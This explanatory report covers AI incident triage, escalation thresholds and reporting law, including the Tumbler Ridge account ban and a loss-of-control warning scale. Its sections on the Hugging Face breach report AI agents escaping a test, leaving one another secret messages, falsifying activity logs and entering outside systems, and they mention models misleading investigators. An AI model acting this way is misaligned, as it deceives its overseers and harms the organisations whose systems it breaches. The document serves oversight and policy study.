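Automated triage helps the overloaded team despite discarding three real cases. It makes the careful team slightly worse at finding real cases, although it saves them a lot of reading. A trial that reported only the reduction in alerts, or only the model's accuracy, couldn't distinguish these outcomes. It would have to compare how many real cases people found with and without the software, and someone would have to read a sample of the discarded alerts.

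### Teams that watch AI systems

These findings apply to AI safety teams only by analogy. The closest match is probably the security analyst, who also reads records of what a system did and often finds an innocent explanation. A nurse can learn within seconds whether an alarm was real by looking at the patient, but someone reviewing a chatbot conversation for signs of suicide risk may never find out what happened to the user, and so has less opportunity to learn which alerts deserve attention.

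Low precision could be especially damaging for such teams. Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right, which is called *probability matching*. If precision were 1%, a reviewer who did this and couldn't tell the alerts apart at a glance would properly check one alert in 100 and find about one real case in 100. If a second, independent check raised precision to 32%, the same reviewer would find about a third of the real cases that reached the queue. Better precision might therefore make reviewers more attentive as well as save them time.

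The tornado studies are more relevant to warnings for customers. They give a vendor little reason to withhold a well-founded warning just because it might be false, particularly if the vendor sends only one or two a year. Weekly warnings would be closer to the situation in Ukraine.

An AI company could test its own reviewers instead of relying on analogies. With their general consent and a safeguard against anyone contacting a user by mistake, it could mix known cases into the review queue and record how many they catch. If they catch 45 of 50 on quiet days but 35 of 50 on busy ones, they probably have too little time, and the company needs fewer alerts or more reviewers. If the same drop appears between their first month and their sixth with no change in workload, they are probably getting used to the alerts, and rotating them to other work may help more.

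## When should an alert be escalated, and to whom?

Whoever reviews an alert usually has to decide what to do before anyone knows whether the incident is real. Acting on a false alert wastes money and can hurt people, while waiting lets a real incident grow. How likely an incident must be to justify acting depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### A threshold based on costs

Let *p* be the probability that the incident is real and *C* the cost of acting when it isn't. Let *L* be the net loss averted by acting when it is, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. On average, acting is better than doing nothing when

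p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

In the road-salting experiment, *C* was the $1,000 spent on salt and *L* was $4,000 (the penalty minus the cost of the salt), which gives the 20% threshold.

Suppose the coding agent's vendor estimates that acting on a real file-deletion fault would avert a net loss of $50,000. Cheap actions then need much less evidence than expensive ones:

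| Action | Cost if there is no fault | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Look: an engineer checks the complaints against session records | $1,000 | 2% |
| Limit: the agent must ask before deleting anything | $5,000 | 9% |
| Roll back: the vendor withdraws the update | $20,000 | 29% |
| Notify: the vendor warns every customer | $30,000 | 38% |

The costs are invented, and different costs could change the order. A private message to the company that supplies the language model might cost no more than an inquiry, so it could come early. For simplicity, the table also uses the same $50,000 loss throughout, although limiting the agent might avert only part of it.

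If the vendor has had similar alerts before, their precision is a natural estimate of *p*. But a probability above an action's threshold shows only that the action is better than doing nothing. If four in ten such alerts are real, an immediate rollback gains $8,000 on average (0.4 × $50,000 − 0.6 × $20,000). An inquiry that finishes before any of the avoidable loss happens costs $1,000 and prevents the needless rollbacks, for an average gain of $19,000. Rolling back immediately is better only if more than about 55% of the avoidable loss would happen during the inquiry. The vendor can often limit the agent while the engineer investigates, which makes waiting safer.

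### Where the rule is hard to apply

A new kind of fault has no past alerts from which to estimate a probability, but a rough range may be enough. If staff think the chance is between 5% and 25%, they should investigate but not yet roll back, whatever the exact figure. They need a better estimate only to decide whether to limit the agent.

Catastrophic losses are a bigger problem for this rule. With a possible loss of $10 billion, a $20,000 rollback would be worthwhile at a probability of one in 500,000, so nearly any alert would justify it. A team that received hundreds of alerts a day would constantly withdraw its product, and staff would soon stop taking the alerts seriously. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) says that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control over AI a priority. The rule supports acting at that probability if the loss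 averted is at least 19 times the cost of acting, but it can't set a useful threshold when nobody can estimate either the loss or the probability. For such harms, it is probably better to agree in advance on specific evidence that would stop the work, such as an agent reaching the internet from a network that should have no connection.

A wrong decision may also harm people who had no part in making it. A vendor that delays a rollback may pay some refunds, but the customer loses her records. A company that wrongly reports a user to the police spends an hour on paperwork, while officers may come to the user's home. If the company considers only the harm to itself, it will roll back too rarely and may report people too readily.

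### An escalation ladder

Nobody can work through these estimates at three in the morning, so it helps to agree on the steps beforehand. A ladder for the coding agent's vendor might look like this:

| Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | What that person can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alert about deleted files | Engineer on duty | 1 hour | Stop the update from reaching more customers |
| Two confirmed deletions, or one with no backup | Incident lead | 2 hours | Withdraw the update or switch off a feature |
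| Customers have lost data | Head of product | 24 hours | Warn customers and the model's supplier |
| Injury, serious crime or a legal duty to report | Chief executive, with a lawyer | Legal deadline at the latest | Contact a regulator or the police |

Each role needs a named person and a deputy on the rota, because an alert sent to a whole team can leave everyone assuming someone else is handling it. If a time limit passes without a decision, the alert should automatically go to the next level, and the update should stay paused.

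In the invented case, the engineer on duty had to find the head of product before anyone could withdraw the update. With this ladder, she could have stopped it from reaching more customers as soon as she confirmed the first deletion. She would sometimes pause a harmless update, but a short pause does little damage, so she should need little evidence to order one.

An escalation ladder could also include a rule that an alert moves up a step if any part of it remains unexplained. Time limits would not have been enough at OpenAI in June 2026, because responders reached a decision about the alert but their explanation didn't account for the agents' message board.

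The scheme that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose for the Institute for Security and Technology serves a different purpose. It has a baseline and five warning levels, modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels, and describes the overall risk of losing control of AI:

| Level | Main criteria, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs of loss of control anywhere |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
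| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in products, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across products, or two or more warning signs in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The warning signs include deception, resisting shutdown, and acquiring resources without permission. A shared scale like this could help companies and governments discuss the same evidence, but it doesn't specify who must act at each level or how quickly. The levels also overlap. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but they also concealed some of their actions and harmed another company, which are signs of level 4. It is unclear from the wording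 whether one case with some level 4 features is enough to reach that level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use.

### The account banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Whether to report a user to the police is among the hardest decisions, because a mistake can seriously harm an innocent person. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. According to DW, she then killed five children and a teacher at a local school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but not told the police.

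OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canadian ministers (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and should be referred to the police. They banned it in June 2025 but did not refer it, because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the conversations described gun violence. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, despite a system meant to detect people who return after a ban.

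To judge how likely an attack was in June 2025, the reviewers would have needed to know what share of people with similar conversations go on to attack someone. The later shooting doesn't reveal that share. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and that referring a real attacker to the police prevents the attack one time in ten. Of 10,000 people referred, ten would be real attackers, and the police would stop one of them. The other 9,990 were never going to attack anyone. Under the cost rule, the referrals are justified only if preventing that one attack outweighs the harm of 9,990 mistakes. That may seem an easy choice if each mistake leads to a polite phone call, but much less so if it leads to an armed raid on someone who was writing a novel.

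Supporters of a lower threshold can point out that, after automated systems flagged the conversations, people read them and found them serious enough for a ban. A ban doesn't stop someone from planning violence, and it may leave the company unable to see what they are doing. Unlike a chatbot company, the police can check for weapons or earlier threats. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, say OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times, and they argue that Canada should bring chatbots under its planned law on online harms.

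In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) accepts that a referral would have been better in hindsight, but opposes lower thresholds. He argues that they would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and expose some of them to police investigations, or worse. The same standard would presumably apply to emails, text messages and stored documents, and so to almost everything people write. He would require companies to publish their criteria for escalation and the number of disclosures they make to the authorities each year. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* also reports that experts urged caution about a new law.

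OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. The Next Web (2026) reports that a user no longer has to discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral. O'Leary says that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that the company would refer the banned account if it discovered it today. She wrote on 26 February that the work on the criteria dated from several months earlier, so it may have begun before the shooting. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

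In the current process described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a person examines the context of an automated flag, then dismisses it, acts on it or passes it on for closer review. OpenAI can ban the account, and the user can appeal the ban. OpenAI also refers some cases to the police.

The old requirement was probably too strict, because someone planning an attack has no reason to tell a chatbot every detail. But we can't tell whether the new criteria are too loose without knowing how many people they affect. OpenAI lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but its headline figures leave out referrals about violence. Publishing the number of those referrals, and how many led the police to find a real threat, would make the debate about the threshold much better informed.

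The dispute has moved to governments and courts. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". In July, the provincial government was planning legal action over OpenAI's failure to notify the police (Strickland, 2026, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). In September, the province asked for a change to Canada's Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

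Some important facts are still disputed or private. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) describes OpenAI's court challenge to the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026), published in November, covers a media report alleging that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories. If that is true, the model itself also failed, and better safeguards on its answers might have helped whatever OpenAI decided about contacting the police.

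### What the law requires companies to report

Laws on AI incidents mostly cover failures of the AI system, so they would probably not have required OpenAI to report a user's violent messages. They are also recent. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. The main European and American duties are now as follows:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | In force |
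|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, on high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | August 2026, according to the Commission's 2025 notice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, on the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
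| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents as California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents as California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

In the EU, a *serious incident* is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an "early warning system" for authorities as the first aim of reporting under Article 73. But an incident meets this definition only after it has caused harm, so a report may warn about the next incident without helping to contain the current one.

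California's definition of a *critical safety incident*, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

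Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. An earlier version of New York's law set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version follows California's definition.

Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. A company that takes two months to notice a problem still has 15 days to report it. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish anonymised annual summaries. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but other developers could wait up to a year for a lesson they need immediately. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny.

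None of these laws would clearly cover the coding agent's deleted files. The American laws apply to the developers of the most advanced models, not to a small vendor that rents one, and they don't cover ordinary data loss. Matias and Zhang criticise New York's law for defining the models it covers by the resources used to train them, because the harm an agent can do also depends on its tools, its autonomy and where people use it.

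### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a California emergency-services official said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The first three parts of the definition support that view, since nobody reported a death or injury and the damage was far short of a catastrophe.

The part about deception is less clear. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, which could count as deceiving the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. Someone would still have to show that this conduct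 materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and the law has no simple test for that.

The chair of the state legislature's privacy committee said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the breach.

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, the office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided were insufficient. It then sent both companies formal requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

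Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had a duty to report the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the breach, because it caused none of the four harms listed there. The Commission's guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

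This uncertainty has already affected a later case. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. A company that is unsure can still report, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

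Developers should also tell the victim directly, even when they have reported the incident to a regulator. Fischer and Presta describe an OpenAI agent that breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, by emailing a general public inbox. It has apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The affected organisation can close accounts and replace passwords, so the developer should usually tell it first, even if the developer knows little more than the time and address of the intrusion.

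### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to its operator. Outside investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases, including near misses. The developer would then have to plan how to fix the failure, and someone would check that it did so and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

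With these changes, the rules would clearly have covered the Hugging Face breach. Depending on its wording, a near-miss rule might also have covered the earlier signs on OpenAI's own network. But OpenAI's responders had not recognised how serious those signs were. A duty to report works only once someone has recognised that the signs are serious, so better reporting depends on better triage.

Opponents worry about wider reporting duties. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves room for experimentation because it is based on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. The state's emergency-services office says the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither applies well to the Hugging Face breach, which was neither hypothetical nor an ordinary security incident.

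The stronger practical objection is that regulators would receive too many reports to read if a rule covered every suspicious action. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts flagged 9.2 million of them and found four serious incidents. A rule limited to confirmed access to an outside system would produce very few reports. Lawmakers could also, for example, require a report of such access within 72 hours and a short quarterly summary of attempts that the developer blocked.

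Companies may also hesitate to report because the information could be used against them in court. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting them from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI suggests a trial of such safe harbours. If the protection were too broad, a company could escape the consequences of negligence by reporting it. A narrower rule could prevent claimants from using the report itself as evidence but still let them sue over the harm using other evidence.

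The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows why independence matters. OpenAI gave the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research access, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore describe what the agents did, but could not assess whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents earlier.

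A mandatory investigation could cover those subjects, though a company might reasonably object to giving outsiders its trade secrets or details of unrepaired weaknesses. Investigators could show these to the regulator and leave them out of the public report. They would also need agreed methods, but Matias and Zhang point out that there are no standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents. They add that models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards, can have incentives to mislead investigators. Investigators should therefore not rely on an agent's own account of what it did, and should compare its logs with records it could not have altered, such as those kept by the company whose systems it entered.
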